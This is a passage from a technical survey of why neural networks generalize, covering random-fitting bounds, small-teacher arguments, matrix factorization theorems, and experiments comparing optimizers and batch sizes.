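They estimated P(S) for 10,000 training images with a Gaussian process and expectation propagation, after merging the ten classes of each dataset into two.

| Data | Network | Error of trained networks | Bound |
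|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^(−620), whereas coin flips would match all 10,000 labels with a probability of about 10^(−3,010). When the researchers corrupted more of the labels, the bound rose along with the measured error. For CIFAR-10, however, the bound ranges from slightly below to slightly above the 50% error that coin flips would achieve.

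The theorem covers random fitting networks, but the measured errors come from trained ones. Any optimizer that trained the convolutional network to an error below 13.4% on MNIST would satisfy the bound, whether or not it sampled from the posterior. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior.

### Random formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proved a guarantee for a simpler model, in which the lower bound on p comes from a known theorem instead of an estimate. The learner builds large logical formulas at random and keeps the first one that fits. Each formula is a branching tree. Every branching point is AND or OR with equal probability, and every end point is a randomly chosen input bit or its negation. If the smallest tree for the target has L branching points and there are k input bits, then

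p ≥ ¼ × (1 / 8k)^L

This lower bound does not depend on the size of the random trees, so they can be much larger than the target requires without weakening it. The basic argument limits the error to about 9% when the inputs are black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the target needs 10,000 branching points, and the learner has a million examples. Berchenko estimates that guessing would still do better than chance for targets with around 350,000 branching points, but the formula gives a limit of about 80,000.

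Berchenko argues that learners build a function from random parts, and that this process favours simple functions. A learner that chose uniformly among functions would still fail to generalize, but on this argument it is the wrong comparison.

### Small networks inside large ones

To explain this preference, Buzaglo and colleagues imagine a computer that takes strings of a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and reads each one only up to the first "END" marker. If a function has a 20-bit description, including the marker, the other 980 bits can be anything, so a random string produces this function with probability at least 2^(−20). If the strings had no spare bits and every valid description were equally likely, short descriptions would have no advantage.

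A large network has spare parameters in the same sense whenever a small network could compute the target exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. In their setup, every parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

Suppose the teacher and student each have 10 inputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms, and the teacher has 3 hidden units while the student has 100. The student computes the target if three of its hidden units copy the teacher's weights and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. The 970 incoming weights of those 97 units then don't affect the output. Only 130 of the student's 1,100 weights need particular values, so p is at least Q^(−130). With Q = 16 and 10,000 examples, the error is at most 3.6%. Counting all 1,100 weights would give a bound of 30.5%.

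In a deeper student, the units that copy the teacher must also ignore the extra units in the layer before them. Let layer l have d_l units in the student and t_l in the teacher, with layer 0 as the input. For networks of the same depth, and activation functions that turn 0 into 0, the theorem is

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (t_l × d_(l−1) + t_l)

The bound improves if each unit also multiplies its weighted sum by a scale factor of its own, as some standard normalization methods do. Setting the scale factor and the bias to zero then switches off an extra unit, whatever its weights are:

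ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (t_l × t_(l−1) + 2d_l)

If the teacher has 10 units per layer and the student has 1,000, each middle layer of the student has about a million parameters. About 10,000 of these need particular values if the student has no scale factors, and 2,100 if it does.

The simplicity-bias bound gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, which leaves a gap in the case for simplicity bias. The teacher argument fills part of that gap with a lower limit, which applies only to functions that a small network of the same kind can compute.

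Parity is a good test, because random networks almost never compute it. One hidden layer of 20 ReLU units with small whole-number weights can compute the parity of 20 bits. If the student has 100 hidden units and 64 possible values per parameter, 521 parameters need particular values. The lower limit on p is then about 10^(−941). Yet the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error below 5% after about 44,000 examples, or 4% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. A function can therefore be extremely rare among random networks and still be learnable by random fitting, given enough data. (The guessing itself would never finish.)

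It is harder to say whether real data have small teachers. For ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be to guarantee the error rates of two standard networks, assuming 2-bit weights. For an 18-layer residual network with 30% error, the teacher would need about an eighth as many channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) per layer, or 241,000 parameters in all. For a 50-layer network with 25% error, it would need a twentieth as many channels, or 159,000 parameters. Such a teacher would have to label every image correctly, while the full-sized networks get a quarter or more wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, and that they cannot check whether these teachers exist.

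### Imperfect teachers and wrong labels

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, drop the requirement that the teacher be perfect. They also let the random network make training errors by drawing its parameters with a probability that falls exponentially as training error rises. The network's error is then at most the error of any chosen teacher plus a penalty for that teacher's size. A small teacher that is right 95% of the time may therefore give a better guarantee than a huge one that is always right.

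This suggests measuring a dataset's complexity by C(ε), the size of the smallest network with error ε. If C(ε) grows like ε^(−k), the bound falls like n^(−1/(k+1)) as the training set grows. In slides on the work, Dziugaite and Roy compare this rate with how fast the measured errors of trained networks fall. Where the errors fall more slowly, they conclude that C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−k). That conclusion requires trained networks to do at least as well as the random ones in the theorem, which the theorem does not prove.

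Wrong labels are a different problem, because a network that fits them has to disagree with the true rule on the training set. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, analysed this case for deep networks with binary inputs and mostly binary parameters. They showed that a network can memorize which of n labels are wrong using about n × H(q) weights, where q is the share of wrong labels and

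H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is the number of bits per example needed to record which labels are wrong. For q = 10% it is 0.47. Combining this network with the teacher gives a network that fits all the labels, so the volume argument applies. But the number of bits needed to memorize the wrong labels grows in proportion to n, so the bound levels off instead of falling to zero. For q = 10% it levels off at about 28%.

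The result is sharper if the label errors are independent of the inputs. When the test labels contain the same noise, the network's test error settles near 2q(1 − q), or 18% in this case, while the true rule would have an error of 10%. Against correct labels, the network's error is about 10%, the same as the noise rate. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the error is worse than the best possible but much better than chance.

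In the label-noise experiment by Mingard and colleagues, about 10% of the training labels were wrong and the estimated posterior had an error of 5.80%. If Harel and colleagues' result carried over to those networks, the true posterior would have an error near 10%. That would fit the suspicion that the Gaussian-process formula allowed functions that missed some of the wrong labels. But the theorem concerns a different kind of network. It also requires the number of training examples to be well above d² log₂ d, ignoring constants, where d is the number of input bits. For 784 pixels, that threshold is about 6 million.

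### Deep lifts

With continuous weights, the counting argument fails because a random weight has zero probability of equalling the teacher's. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a continuous version for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof requires the training data to keep a minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For data without a built-in gap, they found that this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than with discrete weights.

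Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth. They draw the parameters uniformly between −M and M, and keep a network if all its training outputs are within τ of the right values. An output on a new input counts as an error if it is off by more than τ. The teacher has width w and depth d and stays within τ/2 of the target on every possible input. The student has width W, greater than w, and depth D, at least d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's error is below

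[C × wWD × ln q + ln(1/δ)] / n

C depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Here q corresponds to the number of possible values per weight, and ln q grows roughly in proportion to d. The error is therefore of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof constructs a large set of students that all behave like the teacher, which Madhow and Wang call deep lifts. In each layer, w units carry the teacher's signals, and the weights connecting these units across layers lie in short intervals around the teacher's values. The other W − w units have very small weights from the carrying units and biases close to −M, so their sums are always negative and the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The weights leading out of these units are multiplied by zero, so they can take any value between −M and M.

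If w is 10 and W is 1,000, a middle layer has a million weights, of which 990,000 are free. The other 10,000 weights and the 1,000 biases must lie in short intervals, each of which reduces the volume by a factor of at most q. The product wW in the bound comes from these constraints. The rest of the proof divides volumes as in the basic argument. The volume of networks that fit the training data but are inaccurate shrinks like e^(−εn), while the deep lifts all fit and their volume does not depend on n.

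The factor d arises because each layer of the teacher can amplify a small change in an earlier weight. In the worst case, the intervals must therefore shrink exponentially with the teacher's depth, and taking the logarithm turns this into a factor of d. Some deep teachers are much less sensitive to such changes, and the bound is better for them.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000, D = 10 and M = 1, with ten inputs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ of 0.1. Even if C were 1, the bound from the general formula would fall below 100% only after about 6 million examples, for a student with about 9 million parameters. The result matters mainly because the bound grows only with W, while the number of parameters grows with W².

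The bound also depends on finding a small teacher. Madhow and Wang derived a bound that assumes only that the target is smooth. For a target with ten inputs and bounded second derivatives, the bound on the average size of the error falls like n^(−1/11), so halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Since the bound is proportional to W, it cannot explain why wider networks often generalize better. It doesn't show that they generalize worse either, because it is only an upper limit. Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks did about equally well at most widths. But for a fixed training set, the bound guarantees nothing once the student is wide enough, so it doesn't contradict the opposite result that Alexander and colleagues proved for wide matrix factorization.

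The theorem on corrupted labels has the same weakness. An adversary sees the training inputs and then shifts up to m of the n target values by a limited amount. The error is then of order W(wD + m)d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The narrow spike that the proof adds at each corrupted example consists of four ReLU units:

σ(z − a) − σ(z − a − s) − σ(z − a − 2s) + σ(z − a − 3s)

Here σ is the ReLU function and z is the first input number. The sum is zero up to a, rises to s, stays level for a distance s and then returns to zero. A suitable output weight scales this spike to the required correction. The spikes must be narrow enough to miss all the other training examples, so s shrinks roughly like 1/n². Random fitting networks need not contain such spikes. The construction only shows that networks that fit the corrupted data occupy enough volume.

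If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the labels, the bound cannot fall below order W times that share. With 100 units per layer, corrupting 1% of the labels makes this product 1, and the guarantee is then vacuous. The depth must also grow in proportion to n, and the guarantee eventually gets worse as n increases. Harel and colleagues' bound does not have this factor of W, but their proof requires discrete weights.

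### From random fitting to SGD

All these theorems concern parameters drawn at random from those that fit, or nearly fit, the training set. Madhow and Wang call this learning rule unrealistic and the main limitation of their work. They also prove a version for classification in which, among networks that fit the training set, those with lower cross-entropy loss are more likely to be drawn. This resembles one of SGD's biases, but the networks are still sampled at random rather than found by following the slope of the loss.

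Berchenko goes further and treats very wide networks as the same Gaussian process conditioned on the data, whether they are found by gradient descent or by guessing. Lee and colleagues' analysis of infinitely wide networks contradicts this, except when gradient descent trains only the last layer.

Buzaglo and colleagues observe that an algorithm can generalize badly only if it has a substantial chance of reaching the inaccurate fitting networks, which occupy a small volume. They leave open when practical training methods do so. Peleg and Hein showed that SGD reliably reaches functions that guessing rarely finds. In their experiments those functions generalized better than typical ones, but a small volume alone does not rule out SGD reaching worse ones.

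The theorems could be extended to SGD if we knew a number K such that SGD is never more than K times as likely as the Bayesian posterior to end at any given function. SGD's chance of ending at an inaccurate function would then be at most K times the posterior's. In the example with 1,000 training examples, even if K were a million, SGD would have less than a 0.1% chance of an error of 20% or more. SGD would therefore not need to match the posterior closely, but none of these proofs establishes a value of K.

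## A proven case where random fitting fails and gradient descent succeeds

The bounds on random fitting weaken as networks get wider. Alexander and colleagues proved that random fitting itself can get worse with width in a simplified model called matrix factorization. As the model gets wider, random fitting ends up no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data, while gradient descent can still recover the target. To their knowledge, this is the first proof that random fitting can do worse than gradient descent.

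### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix, or table of numbers, has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second row. Any number would fit as the missing last entry. But if we know that one row is a multiple of the other, the missing entry must be 6. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one. In a matrix of rank r, every row is a combination of the same r rows.

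Matrix factorization writes the unknown matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, where W₁ has k rows, W₂ has k columns, and k is the width. This is a network with two inputs, k hidden units, two outputs and no bias terms. Each column of W is the network's output when one input is 1 and the other is 0. With k = 1, the product always has rank one, so any exact fit sets the missing entry to 6. With k = 2 or more, the product can equal any 2 × 2 matrix, so the three known entries no longer determine the fourth.

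In the general problem, the target W* has low rank, and each training example is a measurement

y_i = ⟨A_i, W*⟩

The brackets mean that each entry of W* is multiplied by the matching entry of a known matrix A_i, and the results are added up. In the 2 × 2 example, each A_i has a single 1 and three 0s. The test loss is the average squared error on measurements orthogonal to all the training ones, such as the missing entry. Deeper versions multiply d weight matrices and can apply an activation function σ between them:

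W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) ⋯ σ(W₁))

Random weights almost never match real-valued measurements exactly, so guess and check accepts a draw if its training loss (the average squared error on the measurements) is below a threshold ε.

### What width does to random fitting

The width theorem covers activation functions that are anti-symmetric, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). Examples are tanh, sine and the linear case, in which σ changes nothing. The weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, and the standard scaling shrinks them as the width grows so that the outputs keep the same typical size. For any fixed ε and any test loss a,

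P(test loss < a | training loss < ε) − P(test loss < a) → 0 as k → ∞

With bell-curve weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

The proof uses the Gaussian-process limit, in which the entries of a very wide random product follow a joint bell curve. The entries are also uncorrelated, because the weights have independent random signs. Under a joint bell curve, uncorrelated entries are independent, so knowing some entries doesn't help predict the rest.

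In the 2 × 2 case, the three known entries carry less information about the missing one as the width k grows. A matrix has rank one only if W₁₁W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁. Across random draws of a linear factorization, the correlation between these two products is exactly 1/k, so it falls from 100% at width 1 to 1% at width 100. At very large widths, guess and check fills in the missing entry with a random number centred on zero, whatever the other three entries are.

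The activation matters because it affects the covariance κ between a wide network's outputs for two inputs. Anti-symmetric units have an average output of zero, which keeps κ at zero between different columns of W. ReLU units have a positive average output, which in a network with one hidden layer leaves a correlation of 1/π (about 32%) between entries in the same row, however wide the network is.

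Photographs also overlap with one another, so κ between them is not zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that wide image classifiers fail under random fitting, and the infinite-width posterior classified digits well.

The theorem's most important limitation is that it holds the threshold ε fixed, so it does not rule out that, at every width, a small enough ε would make guess and check generalize. In the proof, the random product's probabilities differ from those of the independent table by up to c/√k, where k is the width and c is an unknown constant. This error must be small compared with the probability of fitting the data. If c were 1 and one draw in 100,000 fitted, the finite-width bound would apply only above a width of ten billion. Alexander and colleagues removed the fixed threshold in a separate theorem, but only for square matrices, depth two, linear activation, normally distributed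 weights and an all-zero target.

### Why gradient descent succeeds

*Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023) proves the matching result for gradient descent at depth two with linear activation. It shows that gradient descent from a sufficiently small random start finds the low-rank target, and that a smaller start leaves less error. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) had proved a similar result for symmetric matrices.

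Both proofs require measurements that approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which is called the restricted isometry property. Two clearly different low-rank matrices then cannot produce nearly the same measurements. The measurements in the 2 × 2 example lack this property, because a matrix that is zero everywhere except in the missing position has rank one, but all three of its measurements are zero. With random measurements, the number required for a given rank and precision grows with the number of rows plus columns, not with the number of entries. A rank-one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries but requires some constant multiple of 2,000 measurements.

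The small start matters because the update to each factor is proportional to the size of the other factor, so tiny weights grow exponentially at first. They grow fastest in the directions that the measurements support most strongly. Suppose two directions both start at 0.001, and the first has ten times the growth rate of the second. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has only doubled to 0.002. The product is then close to rank one, and if it fits the measurements, little error remains to drive further changes.

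Gradient descent would lose this advantage on a very wide linear factorization if the initial weights were of ordinary size. The weights would hardly move during training, as in the infinite-width analysis by Lee and colleagues, and each step would change W by roughly a weighted sum of the A_i. The parts of W that the measurements don't constrain would keep their random initial values, so gradient descent would do no better than guess and check. The proven gap is therefore between random fitting and gradient descent from small initial weights. The theorem requires their variance to shrink with the width k at least as fast as k^(−13.5), which is a factor of 10^(−27) at width 100.

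The two methods thus draw their weights from different distributions. If guess and check used such tiny weights, nearly every draw would give a matrix close to zero and fail to fit the data. At a fixed width, the rare draws that did fit would have nearly the smallest sum of squared weights that fitting allows, which tends to favour low rank. The width theorem does not cover this case, because it keeps the underlying weight distribution fixed while the width grows.

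### What depth does

Adding layers has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved this for linear activation, normally distributed weights and a rank-one target of norm one, again with measurements that preserve the size of low-rank matrices. They rescaled the weights in each draw so that the product of the layers' weight matrices had norm one. Among draws with a training loss below ε, the share whose test loss exceeds a constant multiple of ε is at most of order 1/d, where d is the number of layers. That constant depends only on how well the measurements preserve size.

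This happens because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each layer stretched the strongest direction 1.5 times as much as the next, the ratio between the two would be about 58 after ten layers and 190,000 after thirty. A deep random product is therefore almost rank one before it is fitted to any data. A nearly rank-one matrix that agrees with a rank-one target on the measurements must be close to that target everywhere. The chance that the middle layers fail to produce this structure falls exponentially with depth. The slower 1/d rate comes from the first and last matrices, which occasionally line up badly with the dominant direction and cancel most of it.

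This is an architectural bias that happens to match the target. The theorem does not cover targets of higher rank, which an extremely deep linear product would rarely fit. It also does not carry over to the image classifiers that Peleg and Hein studied, where guessed networks got worse with depth.

### Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues checked both trends on 5 × 5 targets of rank one and norm one, with 15 random measurements. They ran eight trials of each configuration and reported the median test loss. For the width experiments, they used depth two, drew 100 million random weight settings per trial, and averaged the test losses of the draws with a training loss below 0.02. They compared these averages with the test losses from gradient descent started at small weights and from single random draws that ignored the data.

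As the width increased, guess and check got worse until it did no better than the single draws. For a very wide linear factorization of this size, that chance level is an average test loss of about 0.24. Predicting zero for every unseen measurement would give a lower loss, about 0.04, because the random entries only add noise. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activation. It did less well with Leaky ReLU, which the theorem does not cover and which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. The researchers also tried ordinary ReLU, but it set so many entries to zero that guess and check needed too many draws.

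To test depth, they fixed the width at five, varied the number of layers from two to ten, and drew a billion settings per trial. They also used a stricter threshold of 0.0035. Guess and check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. It also improved when they left out the normalization that the depth theorem requires. They stopped at ten layers because gradient descent became too slow.

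The trends for guess and check held for uniform weights, for measurements that reveal single entries, and for rank-two targets with 22 measurements. With rank-two targets, gradient descent did worse at larger depths. It found matrices that fitted the data but had a lower effective rank than the target, so its bias toward low rank had become too strong.

Much of the argument outside the linear, depth-two case depends on these experiments. Alexander and colleagues say that *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* is the only result available to them that guarantees that gradient descent succeeds with a realistic step size and an initialization chosen without looking at the data. For tanh units and deeper factorizations, they proved that guess and check fails at large widths, but they only observed in experiments that gradient descent succeeds.

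### Why the positive theorems still hold

A rank-one target has a very small teacher, a linear network with one hidden unit. The theorems on small teachers still don't guarantee success here, because they also require enough data for the student's width, and the width theorem holds the amount of data fixed.

In Buzaglo and colleagues' bound for students without scale factors, each hidden unit added to a depth-two student with one output increases ln(1/p) by ln Q. With Q = 16 possible values per weight, each extra unit requires about 28 more training examples to keep the error bound at 10%. A 5 × 5 matrix has only 25 independent measurements in total, too few to offset the added width. As width grows, this bound and the one by Madhow and Wang soon exceed 100%, so neither rules out complete failure.

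The weight distributions matter more to the difference than the choice of activation, which cannot explain it because the theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues also covers linear and tanh networks. In the model Buzaglo and colleagues use, a weight is zero with probability 1/Q at any width, so a random student has some chance of having all its extra units switched off. That chance shrinks exponentially with width, but enough data can eliminate the inaccurate alternatives. Alexander and colleagues use weights that are continuous or nearly so in the standard cases, and scale them so that many units each make a small contribution, which produces the independent entries. The construction by Madhow and Wang needs biases and ReLU units, which a linear factorization lacks.

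The two sets of theorems also test generalization differently. The positive theorems draw new examples from the same distribution as the training set, so what a network learns from the training examples can apply to new ones. The matrix theorems measure error only in directions orthogonal to the training set, where fitting the training data helps only if the model connects the measured and unmeasured parts of the matrix.

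Madhow and Wang cite the width theorem as a limit on purely architectural explanations. It shows that a small teacher and a good fit do not guarantee generalization when width grows faster than the data, but practical networks often have large training sets as well as wide layers. The theorem keeps the measurements fixed, so it does not cover the finding by Pakman and colleagues that the advantage of gradient training shrinks with more images.

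## Experiments on batch size, learning rate and choice of optimizer

The matrix theorems compare random fitting with gradient descent from tiny weights, but in practice "gradient descent" covers many training procedures, which differ in batch size (how many examples each step uses), learning rate, and the rule that turns a gradient into a weight change. The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), does not depend on any of these choices. So if two procedures fit the same training set with the same architecture but reach different average test errors, at most one of them can be sampling from the posterior.

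### How SGD, Adam and Muon differ

Most of a network's parameters form matrices. Let W be one of these matrices, G its gradient on the current batch and η the learning rate. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compare three optimizers, whose rules are essentially these:

SGD: W ← W − ηG

Adam: W ← W − ηM / (√V + ε)

Muon: W ← W − ηPQᵀ, where M = PΣQᵀ

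M is a running average of recent gradients. Adam also keeps V, a running average of the squared gradients, and divides each weight's entry in M by the square root of its entry in V (ε only prevents division by zero). A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large. Researchers call optimizers that rescale their steps this way adaptive. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. It splits M into separate patterns of weight changes, whose strengths are the entries of Σ, and sets every strength to 1.

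Suppose the gradient for a 2 × 2 matrix is 5.05 in both diagonal positions and 4.95 in the other two. This is the sum of a pattern with strength 10 and one with strength 0.1. In the strong pattern, all four weights move together. In the weak one, the diagonal weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way. SGD's update keeps the 100 to 1 ratio between the patterns. Adam, if we ignore the averaging, moves all four weights by the same amount, which removes the weak pattern. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, so the changes to the off-diagonal weights cancel and only the diagonal weights move.

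### Perfect fits that generalize differently

In matrix factorization, gradient descent from small weights favours low-rank solutions because it learns the strongest patterns first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain that a simplified Muon, without momentum and with P and Q calculated exactly, learns all the patterns at the same speed. It finishes the weak ones first and never passes through the simpler solutions.

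A task with seven input sources and seven output sources tests how this affects generalization. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into a particular vector. Every source has its own input or output layer, but all signals pass through one shared 64 × 64 layer. The training data covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output sources.

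Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The one trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairings it had never seen, while the one trained with simplified Muon did not. The SGD-trained network's shared layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs. The other network's shared layer had a much higher effective rank, which suggests that it had memorized each pairing separately.

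The architecture and training data were the same, so the update rule caused the difference. But the network is linear, and the unseen pairings lie outside the training distribution, so the experiment resembles the matrix theorems more than ordinary image classification. Dragutinović and colleagues report that a two-layer transformer trained with Muon similarly failed to generalize to related data.

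SGD's bias toward strong patterns can also hurt performance. Another experiment trained networks on handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position revealed its label. When tested on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network mostly classified by the digit by the end of training, while the Muon network mostly classified by the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, however, SGD lost its advantage on images without the pixel, and Muon did better. The researchers suggest that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, and a bright enough pixel is stronger than the digit.

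### Image classifiers

On ordinary image data, the ranking of optimizers depends on the architecture. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues observed that adaptive methods often train faster than SGD but can generalize worse. Ruan and colleagues cite this observation, and their experiments on ImageNet agree with it for a convolutional network, where SGD did better than Adam on distorted images. With a transformer, Adam did better than SGD. Muon had the highest average accuracy with both architectures, although SGD was slightly ahead on two of the four kinds of distortion with the convolutional network.

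The networks also differed internally. In the transformer, the effective rank of a layer's signals, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, averaged 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on top of the frozen networks for four other tasks, including classifying satellite images and car models. Muon's networks did at least as well as the others on all four.

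These comparisons matched the optimizers on amount of training, not on training loss. Muon usually trains faster, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the training data better rather than from which of the equally good fits it finds. Ruan and colleagues did prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider average margin than Adam at equal loss, but only for a one-layer model with idealized features.

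Their results and those of Dragutinović and colleagues can both be right, even though learning many patterns at once helped in one case and hurt in the other. A wide range of features is useful for telling apart car models or recognizing a blurred photograph, but on a task with one shared rule, an optimizer that tends toward a single simple solution does better.

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a version of L-BFGS, a classic second-order optimizer, which uses estimates of how the gradient changes as well as the gradient itself. With early stopping, the two had similar test results but found qualitatively different solutions. Without early stopping, L-BFGS could push the training loss very low and overfit.

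In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimizers to reach particular kinds of solution instead of judging them mainly on speed. In one example, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. The network retained what it had learned from the earlier versions better with Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, works on whole matrices. It also used fewer directions for its internal signals than networks trained with SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step). Muon had the opposite effect in the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, so these results don't support a general rule about matrix-based optimizers.

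### Language models

In language models, the choice of optimizer changes the parameters a great deal but seems to change the predictions in a simple way. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with six optimizers, including Adam, Muon and Soap, using the same starting weights and the same stream of web text. On each of 20,480 batches of unseen text, the loss of the model trained with Muon was about 0.07 lower than that of the model trained with Adam, whether the text was easy or hard.

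The other optimizers followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two models differ only by a constant shift, the models trained with each optimizer rose above 0.95 agreement with the Adam-trained model after about 2,000 steps, even though their parameters and internal signals grew less alike as training went on. The same was true of models with 0.7 and 4.5 billion parameters. In contrast, a model trained on scientific papers or computer code never reached 0.95 agreement with one trained on web text, even when both used Adam.

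This result bears less directly on the dispute over architecture and optimizer than it seems to, even though it looks like strong evidence that optimizers don't matter much to what a network learns. Moderate changes to the architecture also left the pattern intact, so it doesn't favour the architectural explanation either. Each batch was also new to the model, so training never involved selecting among many functions that fit a small training set perfectly, which is the situation the Bayesian posterior describes. The comparison uses averages over batches, which can hide differences on individual words. Agreement was also weaker on text unlike the training data, where Dragutinović and colleagues found their largest differences.

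The differences in the parameters can matter later, when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, specialized dataset). Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained copies of GPT-2 with AdamW and with Muon. Muon's weight matrices spread their strength over more directions, while AdamW's model had sparser internal signals. Fine-tuning each model with the optimizer that had pretrained it gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the original text. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that, at the same loss on the new data, two small models pretrained with AdamW forgot about 1.6 and 2.1 times as much when fine-tuned with Muon-based methods as when fine-tuned with AdamW.

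Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested whether such a mismatch affects the finished model. They pretrained seven versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using Muon for anywhere from none to all of the updates and AdamW for the rest. They then fine-tuned every version with each of the same seven mixtures. Matching the two stages reduced forgetting again but didn't improve the final scores. On six benchmarks, the matched combinations scored between 0.6 points below and 0.3 points above what would be expected from the separate effects of the two stages, which is about the size of the random variation between runs.

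The choice of optimizer made more difference than whether both stages used the same one. Models that used Muon in both stages averaged 18.8% on the benchmarks, and those that used AdamW in both averaged 15.8%. With eight times as much pretraining data, the averages were 27.6% and 22.0%. However, the Muon models had already reached a lower loss in pretraining, so these results don't compare models that fit the data equally well.

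Zhao and colleagues also found that an apparent penalty for switching optimizers during continued pretraining disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination. The effect of an untuned learning rate can therefore be mistaken for a difference between optimizers, which is a reason to be cautious about older comparisons too.

An optimizer's effects on the parameters alone don't count against the sampler claim, which is about functions. The image and toy experiments are more of a problem for the claim because the functions themselves differed.

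### Batch size

The best-known evidence that training settings matter at equal training error concerns batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using either 256 examples per batch or 10% of the training set. They continued until the loss stopped improving and repeated each run from five random starts. These are the five networks for which both batch sizes gave a training accuracy above 99%:

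| Data and network | Training accuracy, small batch | Training accuracy, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% |
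| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% |

Small batches gave higher test accuracy in every comparison, by up to 5.3 points. Stopping the large-batch runs earlier would not have helped, because their test accuracy didn't peak and then fall. Keskar and colleagues attributed the gap to the random variation between small batches, which they thought pushes the network out of poor regions. According to Smith and Le's formula for SGD, going from 256 to 5,000 images per batch on CIFAR-10 at the same learning rate makes this noise about 22 times weaker.

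Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, proposed that networks trained with large batches generalize worse because they receive far fewer updates over the same number of passes through the training set. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. If good solutions lie far from the starting point, a run with few updates may never reach them.

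They first adjusted the learning rate. The random part of an update has a variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so it stays the same if the learning rate grows with the square root of B. A batch 16 times as large then needs a learning rate four times as high. They also changed batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using averages over the batch, to average over small groups within each large batch. Together these changes could reduce the gap from 5% to between 1% and 2%. The gap disappeared when they also trained for as many updates as with small batches. For a batch of 4,096 instead of 128, that means 32 times as many passes through the data.

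This seems to contradict Keskar and colleagues, who trained until the loss stopped improving. But Hoffer and colleagues found that continued training at a high learning rate could improve the final accuracy even after the error on held-out data appeared to have stopped falling. The improvement showed up only when they lowered the learning rate, so a run can look finished too early. Other researchers closed the gap on ImageNet by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after starting with a lower one. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy.

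Hoffer and colleagues showed that large-batch training doesn't have to generalize worse, and they replaced the earlier account of optimizer bias with a different one. The training procedure still matters, because the two kinds of large-batch run differ in test error even though they use the same architecture and data.

Mingard and colleagues saw the effect in the probabilities of individual functions. They trained their network of 1,024-unit layers on even and odd digits, using Adam and cross-entropy loss:

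| Batch size | Learning rate | Mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
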